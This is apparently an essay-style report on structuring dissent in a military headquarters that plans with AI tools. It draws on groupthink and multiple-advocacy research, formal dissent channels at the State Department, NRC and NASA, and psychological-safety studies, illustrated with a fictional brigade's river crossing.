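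McCauley also concluded that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, some advisers went along in public without being persuaded. In Janis's other groupthink cases, advisers seem to have believed what they said. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because anonymous input helps only people who have unspoken doubts.

Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the groupthink model and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few. For a headquarters, the useful part of the theory is probably its advice about leaders and procedures. There is little reason to worry about close bonds among staff.

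### George's design

George proposed multiple advocacy, in which presidents turn the existing disagreements among government departments into a balanced debate. Presidents had often treated these disagreements as a nuisance and tried to suppress them through central control. Under this approach, the leader has three jobs: to make sure that someone argues for each serious option, to even out the advocates' resources, and to watch for breakdowns in the process.

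Besides staff and information, George counted as resources access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies outside the executive branch. An advocate with a good case but none of these will probably lose to someone who has them all, even if that person's case is mediocre. *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos* (Wilt, 2021) lists the other conditions as the president's own participation and enough time for real debate.

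The leader acts as a magistrate, listening to the advocates before choosing. A neutral manager, the "custodian", runs the process, bringing in people to argue for neglected options and opening extra channels of information. The custodian should not also be an adviser or a public spokesman. In the US government the job would fall to the national security adviser, but Burke notes in *National Security Advisor* (2024) that few laws constrain how presidents define that post.

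George identified nine ways in which the process can malfunction. The examples here apply them to the fictional brigade.

| Malfunction | How it might look in the brigade |
|---|---|
| Leader and advisers agree too readily on the problem and the response | Everyone assumes on the first morning that the brigade must cross the river that night |
| Advisers disagree, but not over the full range of options | The debate is about two start times for the upstream crossing |
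| Nobody argues for an unpopular option | No one will propose asking division for another day |
| Advisers settle their differences privately and present a united front | Operations and logistics make a deal in the corridor, and the commander sees one plan |
| Advisers agree that the leader must face a hard decision, but nobody says so | Every section chief thinks one battalion is too worn out to attack |
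| The leader depends on a single channel of information | All news of the ford arrives through one AI summary |
| Only a plan's supporters have examined its key assumptions | The officers who want the upstream crossing also ran its wargame |
| The leader hears an objection but has no qualified group look into it | The commander thanks the engineer for her point about the mud and moves on |
| The leader is impressed by a consensus without asking how it arose | Eight sections concur, and all eight started from the same AI draft |

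George took these from real cases. In early November 1950, President Truman's advisers feared that General MacArthur's advance in Korea would bring China fully into the war. They considered changing his orders but did nothing. Chinese troops then broke contact, the advisers relaxed, and late that month the Chinese attacked in force. Some participants later qualified this account. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, Washington deliberately sought a second source of information only after it had decided to intervene.

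The decision on biological weapons went better. According to I. M. Destler, whom George cites, only the Army really wanted them, but no cabinet secretary would take the political risk of recommending a change, so the question did not reach the president until the Nixon administration's system of formal studies brought it to him. Nixon then gave the weapons up. George also warned that such systems invite the trick of offering a "straw man" option, which resembles the throwaway plans that staffs write to fill a quota.

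Some evidence suggests that the design helps. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which reviews three decades of research, concludes that practices like these have improved policymaking and uncovered avoidable errors. It adds that presidents have applied them unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate. Presidents also aren't randomly assigned to advisory systems, so those who tolerate argument may make better decisions for other reasons.

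Advisers can also debate vigorously with very little knowledge. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers argued hard over whether to intervene at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had surrounded a French garrison. George thought the advocacy was unusually effective, but that none of the participants had based their position on adequate analysis.

### Vietnam and the domesticated dissenter

George Ball, the under secretary of state, repeatedly argued at the highest level of the Johnson administration against escalating the Vietnam War, but the administration escalated it anyway.

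Thomson (1968), who had worked on Asian policy in the State Department and the White House, describes the "domestication" of dissenters in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*. Once Ball began to voice doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball could feel that he had done his duty, and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, but the policy did not change. Johnson greeted another doubter as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", in a friendly way but also signaling to everyone else in the room what the man was about to say.

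Thomson also described why others kept quiet. An official who objects now may lose influence he hopes to use later on something more important, so he waits for an occasion that never quite comes. A major who hopes to command a battalion would recognize this reasoning. Officials who objected without permission could be punished. According to an account that George cites, Vice President Humphrey opposed the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, and the White House excluded him from its inner councils for months.

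By George's standards, Ball was never a proper advocate. He was one under secretary facing the secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs, and nobody gave him resources to match theirs. The custodian, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, also became less of a channel for other people's views and more of an advocate for escalation. *In the Shadow* (Destler and Daalder, 2019) describes how he adapted to a president who disliked debating options and feared that dissent would leak.

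A fairer process might not have changed the decision. In their 1979 book on Vietnam, subtitled *The System Worked*, Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued that presidents heard the pessimistic estimates and largely understood the odds, but thought that losing South Vietnam would be worse than fighting on without much hope of victory. Betts (1983) draws on the book in *Misadventure Revisited*. If Gelb and Betts are right, the problem was what presidents wanted, and no arrangement of advocates would have fixed that. I doubt the record could settle the question, because the minutes would look much the same whether a president considered dissent sincerely or heard it only as a formality.

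A headquarters can at least check whether dissent has become a ritual. When the designated skeptic objects, someone should have to answer in writing or go and find out whether the objection is right. If an engineer has warned about mud at four meetings and no one has inspected the riverbank, the staff is letting her object without taking her objection seriously.

### Two cells and one bridge

Suppose the brigade's first written judgments split between crossing upstream and attacking the bridge directly. The chief of staff, as custodian, forms two cells of four planners. The cell leaders hold the same rank, and each actually favors their cell's option, because a leader picked by lot would only be playing devil's advocate. Both cells get the same reports and equal access to the engineer and the logistics officer. Each also gets its own AI session, which has no access to the other cell's drafts.

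The cells work for four hours, then swap plans and spend an hour writing down the flaws in each other's work. The commander gives each cell equal time, asks questions, and only then expresses a view. The chief of staff stays out of the argument but may send either cell back to cover something it has skipped.

Equal resources become harder to define if only the upstream cell uses AI. Suppose every version of both plans has a 60 percent chance of success, and estimates of that chance have random errors with a standard deviation of five points. The upstream cell has its AI score 20 versions and presents the one with the highest score. The bridge cell has time to score only two by hand. On average, the highest-scoring upstream version will appear to have a 69 percent chance and the highest-scoring bridge version 63 percent, solely because the upstream cell had more scores to choose from.

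The chief of staff can remove that advantage by having a third party score each cell's final plan afresh, with the same method. Rescoring doesn't help if the method itself favors one kind of plan. Even after rescoring, a cell that can search 20 versions will often have a better plan, because some versions really are better than others. The direct attack may then lose because nobody developed it properly. The sensible rule is to give the AI to both cells or to neither. But each option needs an equal chance of having its strengths and weaknesses found, so a cell with poor data may need more help than the other.

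AI could make this kind of equality easier to achieve. A captain with a good model can now produce analysis that once took a whole staff section. But the model won't give her a colonel's standing with the commander, which George's list suggests matters a great deal.

Two planning cells that use the same AI model may not be independent advocates. Suppose one cell argues for crossing a river at a ford and the other for crossing at a bridge. If each asks the model for the best case for its own option, they will get different arguments. But copies of one model tend to share errors, so if both sessions wrongly assume the ford is passable, the bridge cell will miss the objection it has most reason to look for.

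No experiment described here has tested this with AI, and the nearest evidence is about people. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied four foreign policy issues from President Carter's first two years, when the process came close to George's design. The process did not produce multiple options when the advisers already thought alike. Moens found that the custodian could help in those cases by joining the debate, which George advised against, provided that this didn't become a habit.

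Different models are worth trying in the brigade, but each cell should also list the facts its plan depends on. The chief of staff then sends a person to check any AI-supplied fact that appears on both lists. In this example, that person would go to the ford.

### Time, cost and bargaining

Drafting takes little extra time because the cells work in parallel, though each has only half the planners. The swap and an hour's hearing add two hours to a brigade's planning, or about 8 percent of a 24-hour planning period. That seems reasonable for choosing a basic plan but excessive for almost anything else.

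Deadlines also make people worse at considering alternatives. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, describe an experiment by Mann and Tan in which two groups had the same amount of time for a task. People who were told they would have to hurry produced fewer alternatives and thought less about consequences. A chief of staff might therefore get more from the cells in the same four hours by not telling them that time is short.

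Advocates may also bargain. The upstream cell might offer to add a small attack on the bridge if the bridge cell drops its objections, and the commander would then get a plan that divides the brigade's artillery between two places only to settle the cells' disagreement. George did not want to abolish bargaining, but he thought good analysis could discipline it. A headquarters has an advantage over a committee because the commander decides and the cells don't have to agree. They can propose a combined plan, but the commander should still see the two originals and hear what each cell gave up.

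Too much disagreement is also dangerous. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* describes groups with so many conflicting views that members lack a strong commitment to one another. Given that risk, two cells are probably enough for a plan involving one river.

Destler (1972), replying to George in *Multiple Advocacy*, argued that the custodian has a carefully defined role but no obvious source of power to carry it out. A chief of staff has more power in that role, since the planners have to follow the chief's instructions. Destler also quoted Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. Similarly, a commander may pick the operations officer's plan partly to avoid overruling, in front of the staff, the person who has to run the attack the next morning.

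The commander can make losing less damaging for an advocate by saying beforehand what will happen to the plan that isn't chosen. For example, if the brigade crosses upstream, the bridge cell's plan can become the backup in case the river rises, and the officer who argued for it can say when to switch.

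## Formal channels for recording disagreement

An officer who loses an argument may still think the commander is making a serious mistake. A formal channel lets that officer put the objection on record and requires someone to answer it. Unlike an anonymous note, the objection is signed, so the commander can question the writer. The writer is also supposed to believe the objection, while an assigned critic doesn't have to.

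### How four channels work

In the military, staff sections record disagreement through nonconcurrence. An officer preparing a paper sends the draft to the sections it affects, and each one concurs or nonconcurs. A section that nonconcurs gives its reasons in writing, and by long-standing Army practice the officer attaches a reply before the paper goes to whoever will sign it. The U.S. Army (2021) uses the same terms for its policy publications, and headquarters officials can nonconcur with a draft that affects their responsibilities.

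The State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats object to foreign policy. AFSA's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history by the diplomats' professional association, traces it to a February 1971 bulletin that let officers who disagreed with a report submit a dissenting statement. The department's 1998 rules, *Dissent Channel*, opened it to all employees who are US citizens, provided for a high-level review and made reprisals subject to discipline. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, handles the reply.

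The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has two processes for recording disagreement. Someone who helps write or review a document can file a non-concurrence while the document is still a draft. An employee or contractor who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion under the directive *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023). A panel then studies the issue, a senior manager decides, and the filer can appeal.

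*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA's formal dissent process works at the Goddard Space Flight Center. The two sides first agree on a description of the dispute. Each side then writes down its view of the risks, the two identify exactly where they differ, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the head of NASA. Technical authorities, who are senior engineers, safety officials and medical officers, guide the dissenter through the process. They report separately from the managers whose decisions they review.

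| | Army nonconcurrence | Dissent Channel | Differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Sections asked to review a draft | US citizen employees | Employees and contractors | Anyone, whatever their seniority |
| What triggers it | A draft paper | Disagreement over foreign policy | A position the agency has adopted | A decision already made |
| Who answers | The paper's author, then whoever signs | Policy Planning Staff | A panel, then a senior manager | The next manager up the chain |
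| By when | The deadline for the draft | Normally 30 to 60 working days | Usually months | "Timely", with higher levels if needed |
| Does the decision wait? | Only if the signer chooses | No | No | Not automatically |
| Protection | General rules on reprisal | Ban on reprisal | Ban on retaliation | Ban on retribution |
| Record | Objection and reply attached to the paper | Message and reply on file | Case file | Written account of the dispute and decision |

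*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of six agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that report dissent to leaders from those that try to resolve it. Agencies mostly use the second kind for technical disputes. For example, staff can settle whether a ford is passable by sending someone to look. No such check can settle whether surprise is worth ten more casualties, so the most a channel can do in that case is ensure that the commander hears the objection before choosing.

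These channels still formally exist, but people have recently questioned or weakened parts of the system around them. Under the State Department (2025) manual, staff may still use the Dissent Channel "without fear of pressure or penalty", but in April 2025 the department marked the manual's section on the Policy Planning Staff as under review. *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the administration has also limited the board's power to challenge removals and other punishments. If a manager removes a diplomat over a dissent and gives some other reason, the diplomat now has a weaker route of appeal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve both processes at the NRC.

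### Few filings and few known results

People rarely use these channels. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) counted 404 Dissent Channel messages in the State Department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The scale on the NRC's chart of non-concurrences for 2007 to 2019 stops at 25 a year, in an agency that employed thousands of people.

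A low number of filings could mean that people settle most disagreements by talking, which the NRC wants them to try first. It could also mean that they think filing is dangerous or pointless. POGO found fear of retaliation at the agencies it compared, and few public cases in which a filing changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. The Foreign Service Journal is slightly more hopeful, reporting that some strong dissents influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Such delayed influence is good for the country but does little to help a brigade that will attack within days.

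A headquarters could log what came of each objection, as with a red team's papers, but the share that changed a plan would be hard to interpret, because a commander who listens well in meetings may get only the hopeless objections in writing. It would also help to ask officers, in confidence, how often they seriously disagreed but did not file an objection.

### NASA's objections, from Challenger to 2006

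NASA's history shows more clearly what a channel has to do, because several objections came before disasters that investigators later examined in detail.

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' original advice. Managers below them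 had passed on only the recommendation to launch.

In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers dropped the requests after failing to find an official requirement for them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting the refusal and showed it to colleagues, but never sent it to the mission's managers. The wing failed during reentry, killing all seven astronauts. A right to appeal a formal decision might not have helped much, because the requests had lapsed without much of a decision to appeal.

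The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. According to Hyde and colleagues, the board wanted this authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA first tried giving individual experts special warrants, then settled on separate engineering and safety chains alongside program management.

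Before the space shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recorded in writing that they opposed flying because more foam might break off the tank. The NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch, and Discovery returned safely. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

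The shuttle's return doesn't prove Griffin right, because even with a one in 50 chance of being lost, it would have returned 49 times in 50. But the dissent reached the person making the decision, which had not happened with Challenger. Griffin knew who objected and why, and he took responsibility for overruling them.

NASA wrote a uniform process for handling dissent because, according to its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, some past dissents had not reached decision makers at the right level. By September 2007 the agency was training staff with *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), and in 2020 it renamed the process "formal dissent".

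The process can also help managers. Hyde and colleagues complain about "churn", in which a technical argument drags on and distracts everyone. Most often, they say, people keep disputing a risk the program has accepted, but nobody files a dissent that would force a resolution. Sometimes people threaten to file one to delay a decision. A commander has good reason to want an objection filed early, answered once and closed unless someone brings new evidence.

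### What went wrong with Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and five of its thrusters failed on the approach. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts should come home in it. Rumors of formal dissents circulated in August. *Whither Starliner?*, in The Space Review, reported that officials replied that NASA had not reached a consensus yet, so there was nothing to dissent from.

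That was a fair reading of the rules, but it exposed a gap in them, because people can see where a decision is going weeks before anyone announces it. Investigators later found that NASA's commercial crew managers seemed to have taken a position before hearing everyone, and that this created "organizational silence". Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes one person the investigators interviewed: "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

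The investigators relied on 66 interviews for this part of their report. The Space Review's *We failed them* highlights two findings that matter when designing a channel for dissent. The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case the decision on how the crew would return was made there. Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal of the burden of proof on the night before Challenger's launch.

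The independent authorities felt ignored, but intervention through NASA's governance system still led to more data being analyzed before the final decision. On August 24 the agency decided to bring the Starliner capsule back empty, a decision officials called unanimous. Starliner landed safely, but a thruster in the crew capsule failed during the descent, and the loss of its one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard.

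Interviews held after the fact are weaker evidence because people knew by then that the cautious side had won. Still, the accounts are hard to reconcile with what officials said in 2024. The program manager had described "a tense technical discussion" without yelling, but people told the investigators that there was yelling. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as its most serious kind of mishap, and its safety panel listed technical authority among the interconnected sources of the agency's biggest challenges. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

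The trouble arose partly because the dispute crossed a company boundary. The journalist Joey Roulette reported that investigators found no clear path for resolving conflicts between the NASA and Boeing teams. A headquarters that uses a contractor's AI could have the same problem. If the contractor's engineer notices that a data feed has stopped updating, she should also be able to file an objection, as contractors can at the NRC.

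### A nonconcurrence with an AI's ranking

Suppose an AI system ranks the fictional brigade's upstream crossing above the direct attack on the bridge, largely because the enemy seems to have stopped patrolling the ford. The intelligence officer has a reason to doubt that. She might file this:

> Nonconcurrence: AI ranking of the upstream crossing as first choice. Maj. Okafor, intelligence, Wednesday 1345. Commander decides at 1600.
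>
> *Disputed input.* The 1330 ranking treats the ford as free of enemy patrols because our log shows none since Monday 2000.
>
> *Evidence.* Fog grounded the only drone watching the ford from Monday 2000 to Wednesday 0730. Nobody was looking. The drone has seen no one in the six hours since, but last week's patrols came about 12 hours apart.
>
> *If the AI is wrong.* A patrol could catch the lead company in the water and call artillery onto it. We would also lose surprise, the main reason to cross there.
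>
> *Request.* Rerun the ranking with the ford marked "not observed". Keep the drone there until 1930 and keep the direct attack ready until then.
>
> *I would withdraw this if* the drone sees no patrol by 1930.
>
> *Commander's answer, reason and time:*

The form identifies one input that someone can check, rather than recording that the AI is unreliable or that the major has a bad feeling about the plan. A fluent summary can easily hide the mistake of treating "no patrols reported" as "no patrols", because the two phrases look almost the same on a slide.

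If patrols still come every 12 hours, six hours of watching will miss them half the time. Suppose the major thought at 0730 that there was a 50 percent chance the patrols were continuing. After six hours without a sighting, that chance falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one in three. An AI that mistakenly counts the whole 41.5 hours as observed would put it close to zero. By 1930 the drone will have watched for a full 12 hours and should have seen a patrol if the timing hasn't changed.

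The rerun is quick and shows the commander how much the ranking depends on the disputed point. If the upstream crossing drops to second place, the ranking depended on an assumption nobody had checked. If it stays first, the ranking doesn't depend on the patrols, at least with the weights the AI used, but the commander may still care about the risk to the lead company. The staff should run each version several times, since the model's answers may vary.

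Some objections won't fit the form neatly. An officer may think the AI ranked the plans by the wrong criteria, or that a plan with acceptable average losses has an unacceptable worst case. She can still name the criterion and say what would follow from a different one. The form should also leave room for an experienced officer who can't yet say what is wrong. An entry such as "I expect the enemy to defend the ford and need an hour to find out why I think so" is weak evidence, but it is more useful than no entry.

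### Answering in hours

If a brigade is due to attack in three days, a Dissent Channel reply that takes 30 working days (six weeks) would come too late to affect the plan. The objection could still inform historians or another brigade's planning.

Even in foreign policy, events can move faster than a formal dissent process. On July 13, 2021, 23 diplomats at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that Afghan forces could soon collapse. Kabul fell on August 15, less than 30 working days later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read and answered the message, so the department did not wait for its usual deadline. That suggests a slow process can move faster when a senior person takes an interest, but a captain working on a plan in the middle of the night can't count on that.

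NASA's rules have long allowed a dissenter to present an urgent case aloud, with everyone affected in the room, and complete the paperwork afterward. A headquarters could use a similar method, which might take less than three hours in the brigade.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1330 | The AI's ranking reaches the staff with its inputs and the time of the decision |
| 1345 | The intelligence officer files her nonconcurrence |
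| 1350 | The chief of staff acknowledges it and assigns the rerun |
| 1430 | The rerun is ready, and the operations officer adds a short reply |
| 1600 | The commander hears both for two minutes each, decides and writes one line of reasons |
| 1930 | The drone finishes 12 hours of watching, and the commander confirms or changes the plan |

The order of events matters more than the exact times. The objection has to come before the decision, as with the NRC's non-concurrence on a draft. NASA's rule that a decision must come first would make the major wait until 1600 to object to a plan that subordinate units were already preparing. She also has to know that the decision is at 1600. People in the Starliner meetings often did not know when their decisions would be made. Army staffs have an extra problem because nonconcurrence developed for papers that circulate for signature, while commanders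 usually choose a course of action at a briefing. A chief of staff who wants the channel to work at a briefing has to set a time for objections, for instance by asking each section to concur or nonconcur on the AI's ranking before the briefing starts.

An objection should not automatically delay the decision. If any officer could delay a plan by filing a form, a section could hold up plans it merely disliked, and the delay might be more dangerous than the risk. A reasonable test is to wait when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the objection is right and a check would show it, *L* is the loss that changing the plan would avoid, and *C* is the harm caused by waiting. With a one-in-three chance of patrols and 30 casualties to avoid, waiting is justified if it would cause fewer than ten casualties. Nobody will know these numbers well, but writing them down shows whether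 the operations officer and the major disagree about the enemy or about the harm from a delay. The commander can often avoid the choice by approving the plan with a condition, in this example that the ford stays quiet.

Someone outside the brigade must also be able to receive an objection that a superior wants to suppress. For a brigade intelligence officer, that could be her counterpart at division, in a role like that of NASA's technical authorities. If her nonconcurrence had no answer by 1600, a copy would go to division automatically. The division intelligence officer couldn't overrule the brigade commander, but could ask a question that the commander would have to answer. This is weaker than NASA's arrangement because the brigade intelligence officer still works for the commander she has objected to.

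An AI system that continuously updates its rankings creates a new difficulty. By the time the major has filed against the 1330 ranking, there may be a 1400 ranking with slightly different numbers, and someone may say her objection is out of date. The objection should therefore attach to the disputed input, the patrol log, so that every later ranking that uses the log carries her note until someone resolves the objection. The headquarters also has to save each version's inputs and output, or nobody will be able to tell afterward what she objected to.

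When a tool gives commanders options within seconds, even a three-hour process is too slow, because no officer could read an option in time to object to it. Officers can instead object in advance. For example, the intelligence section might file a standing objection to any option that treats an unwatched place as empty. The software would then hold back such options until a named person had checked the place or the commander had accepted the risk in writing. Standing objections cover only mistakes that someone anticipated. To give officers time to object to other mistakes, the commander would have to slow the tool down.

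## Whether people feel safe enough to speak up

A fast channel for objections doesn't help an officer who is afraid to use it. Many researchers think a team needs psychological safety, the belief that speaking up won't be punished, before any procedure for dissent can work.

### How researchers measure it

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced the survey that most later studies use. Team members rate seven statements from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and rating it as accurate lowers the team's score.

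Edmondson gave the survey to 51 teams at an office furniture company. Teams that felt safer also reported more learning behavior, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The correlation was 0.80, but the same people rated both, which tends to inflate it. Edmondson therefore also asked managers who received each team's work to rate the team. Their ratings correlated with the team's safety at 0.60 for learning behavior and 0.47 for performance. Since Edmondson surveyed the teams at only one point in time, the results can't show that safety caused either.

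A headquarters that uses this survey should look at more than the average. If seven officers on a staff of eight score 6 out of 7 and the engineer scores 2, the average is 5.5, slightly above the furniture company's 5.25. A commander who saw only the average would think the staff felt safe speaking up, even though the engineer, the only person who knows about the mud, is afraid to mention it.

### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

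In the 1990s, Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected fewer errors where nurses rated their manager and their unit highly, but these units had higher rates of detected errors, according to Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Her interest in the subject began with this unexpected result.

Differences in how sick the patients were didn't explain the result. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors in a month and reports 15, while another makes 30 and reports 10. The first unit looks worse because it reported more errors, even though it made fewer.

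An observer who had seen neither the survey results nor the error rates found large differences in how openly the units discussed mistakes. One nurse said the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager." A nurse in another unit of the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson described this openness as a local matter that depends heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers.

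The study covered only eight units, so it suggests an explanation rather than proving one. The pattern also doesn't always hold. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, summarizes a later study in which units with a poor learning climate reported more medication errors if registered nurses also made up a smaller share of their staff.

The same problem affects any log of mistakes that staff find in AI output. A section that reports none may have an excellent tool, or its officers may not want to admit that they nearly briefed a false fuel estimate. If a commander praises the section with the shortest log, staff will probably report fewer of the mistakes they find.

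### What goes with feeling safe

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples from 117 studies. The table gives correlations with psychological safety, corrected for measurement error. Researchers use "voice" to mean speaking up with suggestions or concerns.

| What the studies measured | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.31 | Too few studies |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
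| Learning behavior | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The link with voice is weaker than one might expect, given that safety is supposed to make speaking up possible. The link with individual performance was 0.40 when the measure was subjective, such as a supervisor's rating, and 0.07 when it was objective, such as a course result. It was also much stronger in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), so estimates from the literature are probably too high.

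These figures are correlations. Safety may lead people to speak up, but people who have spoken up without being punished may also come to feel safe, and a good leader may produce both. Only 13 percent of the correlations came from studies that measured safety and the other variable from different sources.

None of this research was about military staffs planning with AI. Officers can't easily resign, and the person they contradict may write their evaluation, so fear could discourage them from speaking up more than it does furniture makers. But staff members have a stronger duty to report problems than most employees do, so feeling safe could matter less.

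### Silence under a friendly commander

People often keep quiet even when their boss has done nothing to frighten them. James Detert and Edmondson interviewed more than 230 employees of a large high-tech company about times when they had or had not spoken up. According to HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, employees held back ideas for improving the work as well as bad news and dissent.

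Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies in *Implicit Voice Theories* to examine the unspoken rules behind this silence. They write that even without intense fear, speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*). *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, lists five such rules. The right-hand column applies them to the fictional brigade.

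| Unspoken rule | How it might silence an officer |
|---|---|
| The boss identifies with whatever you criticize | The colonel told everyone to use the AI, so doubting its ranking feels like doubting him |
| You need solid data or a solution first | The AI has a number, and the engineer has a bad feeling about the mud |
| Don't go around the boss | The intelligence officer won't send her objection to division |
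| Don't embarrass the boss in front of others | The captain waits until after the briefing, when the colonel has already decided |
| Speaking up hurts your career | The major thinks about his next evaluation |

An open door isn't enough, partly because officers bring these rules with them from earlier jobs and commanders, and a new colonel who says "my door is always open" hasn't contradicted any specific rule. It would be more useful for the colonel to say, "I didn't write this ranking, and I want to hear what's wrong with it in the briefing, even if you can't prove it yet."

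AI could strengthen the rule about data, because a model can attach a precise figure to almost anything. AI could also weaken the rule if the engineer uses a model to work out how much weight a soft riverbank can carry.

### Fear and futility

Some people aren't afraid to object but don't see the point. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* distinguishes the belief that speaking up will bring trouble from the belief that it won't make any difference. The person who told the Starliner investigators "Why bother?" held the second belief.

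Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that the two beliefs have different effects. Their meta-analysis treated voice and silence (deliberately holding something back) as separate behaviors and found a correlation of only −0.15 between them. This is possible because a person can speak up about some issues and stay silent about others. A logistics officer might report every fuel shortage but never say that the commander's whole concept is too ambitious.

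According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, the belief that speaking up would have an impact accounted for 67 percent of the variation in voice explained by the two beliefs together, and the belief that it was safe accounted for 28 percent. For silence, safety accounted for 85 percent and impact for 11 percent. A survey of the same people over six months gave similar results.

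Reducing fear may not be enough to get staff to speak up. In a simple model, an officer speaks up when *pB* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance she thinks her objection has of changing the plan, *B* is how much she values the change and *c* is the harm she expects from speaking up. Let *B* be 100 and *c* be 10. If she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of changing the plan, *pB* is 20 and she speaks up. If the staff then adopt an AI with an excellent record and she thinks her chance has dropped to 5 percent, *pB* falls to 5 and she stops speaking up, even though the commander is no more frightening than before.

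AI may affect dissent most by changing how safe people feel speaking up, but no study described here has measured whether officers or anyone else become less willing to object as they use AI more. The closest evidence comes from short experiments, such as the one in which juniors felt less safe when an AI relayed their objections and the seniors ignored them.

Staff who keep quiet out of fear need protection, such as a ban on reprisals or a private route to the chief of staff, while those who think speaking up is futile need evidence that objections change things. At the next briefing, the commander could name an objection from the last one and say what she did about it. Burris (2022) reports that employees are more likely to benefit from speaking up when the person they speak to can act on it. An officer who doubts an AI's ranking should therefore reach someone who can rerun the ranking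 or choose a different plan, rather than a help desk that can do neither.

A commander can privately ask officers about the last thing they decided not to say, and why. Their answers can show whether they feared punishment ("I'd have been punished for it") or thought speaking up wouldn't change her decision ("you'd already made up your mind"). Counting objections won't reveal this, because officers who object often may still hold back their most important objection.

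Silence is also associated with exhaustion. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies and 34,975 people, found more burnout among people who stayed silent more and spoke up less, with a correlation of 0.36. Burnout could cause silence or result from it. A staff on its third night of planning may be quiet simply because everyone is worn out.

### What leaders have tried

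Researchers know much more about what accompanies psychological safety than about how to create it. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) looked for healthcare programs that aimed to improve psychological safety or speaking up, and found little research on them.

*Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* describes an effort at one hospital system, Johns Hopkins, in which researchers interviewed staff about why people didn't report disruptive colleagues and shared the results with leaders. The leaders then got training and tools, including advice on making reporting safe and not tolerating any retaliation. Many department directors were uncomfortable confronting particular physicians, so the hospital added a short online course and a two-hour workshop where they could practice.

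This design sensibly allowed for silence among senior staff as well as juniors. A colonel, for example, may avoid telling a popular operations officer to stop mocking people's questions. But a case study of one institution can't separate the effect of the training from everything else that changed there. Concerns about a colleague's behavior also differ from objections to a plan.

The evidence that leaders in general affect how safe people feel is weaker than their reputation suggests. In Frazier and colleagues' group-level results, good relations with the leader had a correlation of 0.44 with feeling safe when the same people rated both, but only 0.15 when different people rated each. The lower figure may understate the link, since whether people speak up depends on how they themselves see the leader.

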